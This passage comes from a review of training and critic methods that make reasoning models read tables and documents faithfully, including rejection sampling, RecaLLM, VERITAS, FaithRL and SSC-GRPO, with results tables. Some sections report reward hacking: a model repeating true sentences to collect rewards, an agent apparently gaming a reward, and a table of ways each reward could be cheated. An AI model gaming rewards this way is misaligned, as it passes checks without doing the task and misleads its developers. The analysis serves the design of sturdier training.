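Eight complete reasoning traces are expensive, and the critic can intervene only after the model has built on its mistake. The second algorithm, rejection sampling, checks the trace as the model writes it:

1. The model writes until the next "Wait".
2. The critic compares this segment with the table.
3. If the critic finds an error, the system deletes the segment and the model writes it again.
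4. This continues until the critic accepts a version or the model has used up its eight tries.
5. The model goes on to the next segment, and the process repeats until it reaches a final answer.

In an invented trace for the shop question, the model first writes, "Alder Street is North, 410. Canal Road is North, 320. Dock Square is North, 180. The sum is 910." The critic finds that 410 is Alder Street's figure for 2024, so the system deletes the segment. On the second try, the model writes, "The northern shops are Alder Street, 450, and Canal Road, 320. The sum is 770." These figures are right, but the list leaves out Dock Square, so the critic rejects this segment too.

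The third try gives 450, 320 and 180, which sum to 950, and the critic accepts it. The model then continues, "Wait, have I got all the northern shops? Brook Lane is South, so yes." The critic also accepts this segment, and the model answers 950.

Deleting the error matters as much as detecting it, because later checks cannot copy the wrong 410 once it is gone from the context. In the cycling example, a critic that noticed the missing row in the first list would have stopped the model from reproducing that list three times. But the critic checks only whether the model read the table correctly, so if the third try had got 940 by adding the right figures, the critic should have accepted it.

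### A strong critic and a small one

With Sonnet 3.7 and the correct answers, the largest gain was 11.96 points, or about 59 of 493 questions, for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench. Nobody has the correct answers in ordinary use, but Critic-4B, the small critic mentioned earlier, works without them. It learned from segments of Qwen3-8B's responses that Sonnet 3.7 had labelled.

On 3,600 test segments, half of them faulty, Critic-4B had an F1 score of 78.2%, up from 69.5% before training. The untrained model was only slightly better than a critic that flagged every segment, which would have scored 66.7%. Another version, trained on artificial errors such as swapped columns and deleted rows, did worse on financial tables and on Llama4-Scout's responses.

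The next table shows the results of resampling on all questions. The error rates are for Critic-4B.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, no critic | Accuracy, Sonnet 3.7 with answers | Accuracy, Critic-4B | Error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WikiTableQuestions | 77.14% | 78.94% | 78.25% | 14.04% → 10.08% |
| Qwen3-8B, TableBench | 77.48% | 79.31% | 78.50% | 10.55% → 9.33% |
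| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 63.21% | 63.64% | 63.47% | 33.57% → 31.21% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, WikiTableQuestions | 49.47% | 55.99% | 54.01% | 46.04% → 30.59% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 54.77% | 66.73% | 61.66% | 46.86% → 32.45% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, FinQA | 46.90% | 49.52% | 50.04% | 43.94% → 34.52% |
| Llama4-Scout, WikiTableQuestions | 55.71% | 61.92% | 58.45% | 46.48% → 36.90% |
| Llama4-Scout, TableBench | 54.56% | 57.20% | 56.39% | 38.54% → 33.87% |
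| Llama4-Scout, FinQA | 58.94% | 59.72% | 59.46% | 30.69% → 28.68% |

Critic-4B lowered the error rate and raised accuracy in all nine cases, but many errors remained. Accuracy rose by at most about one point for Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the three models on table questions. On TableBench, that was about five questions.

These figures may also leave out some of the remaining errors. Critic-4B was trained on Sonnet 3.7's labels, and Sonnet 3.7 also produced the error rates, this time with the correct answers provided. If Sonnet 3.7 consistently misses some kind of misreading, Critic-4B will tend to miss it too, and the error rates won't include it.

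On WikiTableQuestions, accuracy rose by about 0.3 points for every point that Critic-4B took off the misreading rate, in all three models. So some misreadings cause wrong answers, but most of the ones removed probably made no difference to the final answer. The 0.3 may overstate the effect of misreadings, because rewriting a segment can also fix a mistake in its logic. To rule this out, the researchers would have to resample the same number of randomly chosen segments and compare the results.

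Yang and colleagues point out that the answering model never changes. It can often read the table correctly on another try, which suggests that many of these errors are avoidable slips. A stronger model that makes fewer slips has less to gain. None of the three models tested is close to today's leading ones, which could gain much less.

### Critics for documents

Similar methods exist for text. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, have a model write several summaries, then pool the sentences. A selector scores each sentence for relevance and support in the source, and penalises repetition. It then picks a fixed number of sentences and arranges them in source order. The method omits a final rewrite, which could introduce new errors.

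The MiniCheck faithfulness score for Llama-3-8B's summaries of groups of news articles rose from 60.46 to 83.15, but the summaries became less similar to human-written ones. People who didn't know which method had produced each summary rated the selected ones as more consistent with the source, though slightly less coherent. These human ratings are a useful check because a selector that uses an automatic scorer can favour whatever such scorers rate highly.

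*Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to guide the search for an answer. The system explores different continuations, and the critic, an entailment classifier, compares each sentence with passages from the retrieved documents. Support raises the answer's score, and contradiction lowers it sharply. Only the best-matching passage counts for each sentence, so a claim that one passage supports and another contradicts can still score well.

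On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, the system with Qwen2.5-7B answered 22.7% of questions exactly right, compared with 18.2% for the strongest earlier system. The new system also selects its documents differently, so the critic may account for only part of the improvement. A correct answer also doesn't prove that every sentence around it is faithful.

All such filters can lower the error rate by making the model say less. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) tested several methods meant to reduce hallucination in a 7-billion-parameter model's image descriptions. Descriptions with fewer hallucinations usually mentioned fewer of the objects present, with a correlation of 0.73 on one test and 0.70 on another. On the first test, only two methods reduced hallucination without mentioning fewer real objects. Unlike a filter that checks only whether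 claims are supported, the table critic has some protection against such omissions because it also rejects incomplete lists.

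## Exact copying and training for reasoning that stays with the source

Most of the remedies so far leave the answering model unchanged. A developer who can retrain the model can also force it to copy exactly or reward it for reasoning that matches the source. Whitecross and Rahimi did both in RecaLLM, the system they built to counter the drop in retrieval after reasoning.

### How a recall span works

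RecaLLM adds a start marker and an end marker to the model's vocabulary. The text between them is called a recall span, and the model produces it as follows:

1. The model reasons as usual until it needs something from the context, then writes the start marker.
2. The software now blocks every token that would not continue an exact match with earlier text.
3. The model chooses among the remaining tokens, one at a time. It can write the end marker at any point.
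4. After the end marker, the model goes back to ordinary reasoning, with the copied text close at hand.

Let c be all the text before the span, and r₁ … r_k the k tokens that the model has copied so far. The set of allowed next tokens is

A = { v : for some position i, c_i … c_{i+k−1} = r₁ … r_k and c_{i+k} = v }

The software finds every place where the copied tokens occur in the earlier text. It then sets the probability of every token to zero, except the end marker and the tokens that come next in those places.

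Take the three northern shops as three rows of text:

> Alder Street, North, 410, 450
> Canal Road, North, 290, 320
> Dock Square, North, 150, 180

If each cell is one token and we ignore the commas, the rule works like this:

| Span so far | Allowed next, besides the end marker |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | any cell in the table |
| North | 410, 290 or 150 |
| Alder Street, North | 410 |
| Alder Street, North, 410 | 450 |

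Once the model has copied "Alder Street, North", it cannot continue with 290 from another row or invent 460. It also has to copy 410, the 2024 figure, before it can reach the figure for 2025.

The software does this matching on an ordinary processor while the graphics chip runs the model, so it adds almost no delay.

### What an exact copy leaves open

The rule guarantees that every recall span is a verbatim piece of the earlier text. In the example with key 2880, if "2880," appeared only once in the text, only the right value could have followed it inside a recall span.

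The model can still copy the wrong row under this rule. If the question is about Alder Street, a span that begins with "Canal Road" will be an exact copy of the wrong shop's figures. The model can also pick the wrong column, because the copied row contains both 410 and 450 and the column names are elsewhere in the text. This gap matters for tables because models confuse columns more often than rows in several of the tests described earlier.

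The earlier text also includes what the model has written. If its trace already contains the mistake "Alder Street, 410 in 2025", a span that begins with "Alder Street" can continue with "North" from the table or with "410" from the trace, which copies the mistake exactly. Whitecross and Rahimi allow copying from the trace on purpose, because a model may need to retrieve its own earlier results. A developer who wanted spans to come only from the source could restrict the search to the prompt.

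The model writes its answer outside the spans, as ordinary text, so it could copy 450 correctly and still write 410 in the answer, though this is less likely with the right figure nearby.

### Training a model to recall

A model has to learn when to open a span and what to copy. Whitecross and Rahimi trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in two stages, starting with worked examples. They collected correct solutions from six other models and had GPT-5.2 rewrite them so that each use of the context became a verbatim quotation between markers. After discarding quotations they couldn't match to the source, they had 1,795 examples.

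The other stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common method in which the model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely. Whitecross and Rahimi used 20,000 questions of ten kinds, with contexts of at most 10,000 tokens and 16 attempts per question. They included some questions that required no copying, such as short maths problems, so that the model would learn not to recall everything.

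The reward R combines scores for format, the answer and the retrieved evidence, each between 0 and 1:

R = 0.2 × R_format + 0.4 × R_add + 0.4 × R_mult

R_add = 0.5 × R_ans + 0.5 × R_ret

R_mult = √((R_ans + 0.01) × (R_ret + 0.01)) − 0.01

R_ans is the score for the answer and R_ret is the score for the evidence. R_add is their average, so an attempt gets some credit for getting either part right. This helps early in training, when few attempts get both right. But an average alone would let the model make up for missing evidence with a good answer. The product term, R_mult, is high only if both scores are high.

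The next table compares this reward with a simpler one that drops the product and gives the average more weight. All three attempts have the right format.

| Attempt | R_ans | R_ret | Average only | With the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no evidence | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Half marks for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Right answer, right evidence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the average alone, a lucky guess would score the same as an attempt that was half right on both counts, but including the product gives the guess a lower score.

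To calculate R_ret, the software compares the model's spans with passages that the training data marks as the evidence. For each passage, it takes the span with the best overlap:

overlap = 2 × shared characters ÷ (characters in the passage + characters in the span)

Exact copying makes it easy to calculate how much the copied spans overlap with the evidence, because every span has a definite position in the text. Copying more text stops raising the score once the overlap is large enough. Copying too many spans, or very short ones, lowers the score. During training, the number of spans per response fell from 20–40 to 5–7, while their overlap with the evidence rose.

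### How much RecaLLM improved

Whitecross and Rahimi tested the trained models on new examples of the training tasks and on two existing collections of long-context tests, RULER and HELMET. RULER is mostly artificial tasks, such as finding planted facts in a long text. HELMET has more realistic ones, including summarisation and answering questions from documents. All the figures below are scores out of 100, before and after training.

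| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup after reasoning, 4K–32K tokens | 23.0 → 97.6 | 13.3 → 90.9 |
| Lookup after reasoning, 64K–128K tokens | 7.5 → 86.3 | 1.2 → 51.7 |
| RULER, average | 81.8 → 92.8 | 80.9 → 87.7 |
| HELMET, average | 37.4 → 53.5 | 35.7 → 53.4 |
| HELMET, summarisation only | 41.3 → 44.0 | 39.2 → 31.0 |

Training greatly improved lookup after reasoning, and the gains extend to contexts more than ten times as long as any used in training. But this task was one of the ten used in training, which gave the trained models an advantage over the originals. RULER and HELMET are fairer tests of whether the skill carries over to other tasks, and average scores on both rose substantially.

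Recall spans helped summarisation least, and Llama got worse at it. A summary rarely requires copying an exact string, and the hard part is combining many passages, so there is little reason to expect recall spans to make summaries much more faithful.

Llama's results were weaker on the longest contexts because it often stopped opening recall spans beyond about 96,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell when it didn't open them, since the copying rule takes effect only inside a recall span.

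Whitecross and Rahimi also trained two reduced versions of the Qwen model. One received no reward for evidence, and the other received the full reward but could write anything between the markers. These scores are averages over all context lengths.

| Version | Lookup after reasoning | Questions needing several passages | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RecaLLM | 92.8 | 62.2 | 71.3 |
| No reward for evidence | 88.6 | 54.8 | 65.5 |
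| No exact-copying rule | 72.1 | 70.2 | 69.4 |

The original Qwen model averages about 16 on lookup after reasoning. Training without the copying rule raised the score by about 56 points, and the rule added another 21. Most of the improvement therefore came from teaching the model to stop and retrieve, and the rest from making the copy exact.

On questions that required several passages, the version without the rule scored 8 points higher. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that freedom to reword helps the model when the exact string doesn't matter. The rule seems best suited to material like tables, account numbers and codes, where one wrong character makes the answer wrong.

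### Why a right answer is not enough

Many reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for correct final answers. Suppose a model is asked which northern shop sold the most in 2025, but reads the 2024 column by mistake. It gets 410, 290 and 150 and answers Alder Street, which is correct because Alder Street led in both years. The reward then makes the whole trace more likely, including the misreading.

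This may be why training on table questions made Table-R1-Zero-7B far more accurate without reducing its referencing errors.

Nie and colleagues found that the traces of very small reasoning models were much less faithful than their answers. The gap widened when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with rewards only for right answers. Its answers to questions about news articles became more faithful, while its traces became less so.

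They also tested whether a false step does harm when the answer is right. They took traces with a right answer and at least one unfaithful sentence, and had GPT-5.2 write five new questions based on that sentence. The DeepSeek model got 59.48% of the resulting questions wrong, and Qwen3-1.7B got 48.75%. These rates exaggerate the danger, because they told GPT-5.2 to write misleading questions and kept only the question in each set of five that caused the most errors. They also didn't compare the results with equally tricky questions based on correct steps. The test does show that a model can give a right answer despite a misunderstanding that matters for the next question.

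### Rewarding search agents for using what they find

A search agent is a model that writes search queries, reads the results and reasons about them before answering. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined several agents whose training had mainly rewarded right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the reasoning that followed each set of search results took those results into account. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the agents Search-R1 and ReSearch scored 0.564 and 0.586, where 1 would mean that all the reasoning passed.

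The judge only had to decide whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. An agent that took a wrong date from a retrieved article might well pass, and an agent that sensibly ignored useless results might fail. The scores are therefore a better measure of whether the agents engaged with their sources than of whether they read them correctly.

One version of Search-R1, whose training also rewarded the right output format, scored only 0.236. It often moved on to the next query without writing anything about the results it had just found.

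Zhou and colleagues propose a training method called VERITAS, which adds two small rewards to the one for a right answer:

R = 1.0 × R_answer + 0.05 × R_results + 0.02 × R_conclusion

R_results measures whether the reasoning takes the search results into account. Calling a large model for every attempt would have been too slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge this by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. R_conclusion uses a simple text search to check whether the answer appears in the last piece of reasoning.

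The version of Search-R1 trained with only the first of these extra rewards did best. Its score for taking results into account rose from 0.614 to 0.718 on HotpotQA, and from 0.608 to 0.697 on average across seven question sets. The share of exactly right answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%.

The model that supplied the reward also produced these before-and-after scores, which is one reason the starting figure is 0.614 instead of 0.564. Some of the gain could therefore come from the agent learning what that model scores highly. The gain in correct answers does not depend on the reward model, but it is small.

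The timing of the extra reward also mattered. Zhou and colleagues normally rewarded only right answers for the first full pass through the data, then phased in the extra reward. When they applied the extra reward from the start, the score for using results reached 0.766, but only 43.3% of answers were right. They think the agent was gaming the reward. They may be right, but the agent was still about as accurate as ordinary Search-R1, so it could also have become more careful about its sources without getting better at answering the questions.

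### Rewarding each sentence of the trace

Nie and colleagues' method, FaithRL, checks each sentence of the trace against the source with HHEM, the trained scorer behind Vectara's leaderboard. FaithRL uses the results in two ways.

When the checker flags a sentence, the system keeps the trace before that sentence and has the model write a new continuation. Unlike the resampling described in the previous section, this happens during training, and the model learns from both versions. Suppose the first version earns a reward of −1 and the new one earns 1. The shared opening gets an average of 0, so training leaves it roughly unchanged, while the model learns to avoid the faulty continuation and prefer the new one.

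FaithRL also gives each sentence its own reward:

- If the final answer is wrong, every sentence in the trace gets −1.
- If the answer is right, a faithful sentence gets 1 and an unfaithful one gets −1.
- Sentences that merely repeat earlier ones lose some or all of their reward.

The researchers added the last rule after the model learned to earn rewards by repeating itself. One question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model wrote over and over, in slightly different words, that Ringo Lam directed one film and Henri Colpi the other. Almost every sentence was true to the source and earned a reward. The model mentioned both men's dates once but never compared them.

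Nie and colleagues trained three small models on 8,000 questions. The table gives averages over five sets of questions with supplied passages. It lists results before training, then after training on right answers only, then after training with FaithRL. Accuracy here is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model | Faithful answers (%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 66.2 → 77.3 → 79.8 | 44.9 → 38.7 → 62.3 |
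| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 → 80.0 → 83.5 | 60.2 → 63.7 → 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 → 81.8 → 91.5 | 69.3 → 69.9 → 73.7 |

Rewarding only right answers made the two Qwen models' answers less faithful, while FaithRL made all three models more faithful than before training, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial. Rewarding only right answers also lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 6 points, which is odd because such a reward should not do that. Something may have gone wrong in that comparison, which would make FaithRL's lead look larger than it is.

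The traces also contained a smaller share of unfaithful sentences. On questions about news articles that the models answered correctly, this share fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. It also fell among the sentences most relevant to the answer, from 19.3% to 5.0% for the DeepSeek model and from 7.0% to 4.9% for Qwen3-1.7B, so the models did not lower it merely by padding their traces with true sentences. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged the sentences, so the gains do not come only from learning to score well on HHEM.

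Most of the benefit for the DeepSeek model's answers seems to come from rewriting faulty traces. Without the rewriting, 67.2% of its answers were faithful, barely more than before training. This suggests that training on a better continuation from the same point helps a model, and that marking a sentence as wrong may not be enough.

### Comparing a step with other attempts

Hu and colleagues, who found that models often get a fact wrong in a long solution but right when asked separately, use no outside source at all. If a model usually knows a fact, most of its other attempts at the same problem should get it right. Their method, SSC-GRPO, therefore has the model compare each step of an attempt with its other attempts. An attempt that supports the step counts as 1, one that contradicts it as −1, and one that does neither as 0. The step's score is

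score = Σ weight × verdict

where the weight is 0.8 for attempts with a right answer and 0.2 for the rest.

Suppose a model attempts the shop question eight times, and in one attempt it writes that Alder Street sold 410 in 2025. In three of the other seven attempts, it writes 450 and reaches the right answer. In the remaining four, it also writes 410 and gets the answer wrong. The step scores 3 × 0.8 × (−1) + 4 × 0.2 × 1 = −1.6. The score is negative because each correct attempt has a weight of 0.8 and each wrong one has a weight of 0.2.

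The score then slightly adjusts how much credit or blame the step receives for the final answer. In a successful attempt, a step whose score is one standard deviation above the attempt's average gets 5% more credit, and no step can gain or lose more than 20%.

After this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 72.2% of a set of maths problems, up from 66.3%. The share of problems it failed because of a fact it knew fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. Hu and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for ordinary GRPO, so some of that drop may come from practice at maths. Across all their tests, ordinary GRPO raised the model's average score from 57.8 to 64.3, and SSC-GRPO raised it to 66.0.

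One result counts against using the method for misread sources. Errors in which a step conflicted with the problem or with earlier steps did not become rarer. Their share went from 7.1% to 7.7%, a change small enough to be chance. These were the study's closest errors to misreading a table, although its problems included no tables or documents.

### What each method needs, and how a model could cheat

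All four methods need access to the model's weights, so a company that uses a closed model through the internet cannot apply them. They also need questions with known right answers.

| Method | What else it needs | How a model could earn the reward without reading better |
|---|---|---|
| RecaLLM | Labelled evidence for most tasks, and software that enforces exact copying | Copy the right passage, then answer from memory |
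| VERITAS | A judge that compares reasoning with search results | Mention the results without using them properly |
| FaithRL | A scorer that checks sentences against the source | Write true sentences that don't help with the question |
| SSC-GRPO | Only the model itself, as judge of its own attempts | Make the same mistake in most attempts |

RecaLLM's evidence reward is the hardest of these to cheat when the data marks the exact passage, because a program can check the position of every copied character. Labelling evidence takes a lot of work for ordinary documents but no extra work for artificial lookup tasks, where the program that writes the table can also record the right row. For questions about long articles, Whitecross and Rahimi had no labelled passages and gave full marks for evidence if the model copied anything of reasonable length, even an irrelevant sentence.

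VERITAS and FaithRL avoid that labelling but depend on the quality of their judges. HHEM is known to miss errors. When Nie and colleagues checked it against human labels, it caught 83% of the unfaithful material in the DeepSeek model's traces. If the 17% it missed were mostly of one kind, such as figures from a neighbouring column, training would reward that kind of error whenever the answer was correct.

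SSC-GRPO needs the least setup, although it made each training step more than 40% slower. It is also the least suited to tables. When a layout is confusing, a model may misread it the same way in most attempts. In the question about which northern shop sold the most, the model would name Alder Street in all of those attempts. They would count as correct, and their matching wrong figures would support one another. An attempt in which the model read the right column would look like the exception.

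A skipped row is even harder for most of these rewards to detect. If a trace lists Alder Street and Canal Road correctly but leaves out Dock Square, it contains no false sentence for FaithRL to flag, and it plainly takes the table into account, which is all that VERITAS requires. The model would lose reward only for the wrong total. RecaLLM's reward can penalise the omission directly when a question has a few labelled passages, because it averages the evidence score over all of them. With three labelled rows, a model that copied two perfectly and skipped the third would get two thirds of the evidence score.
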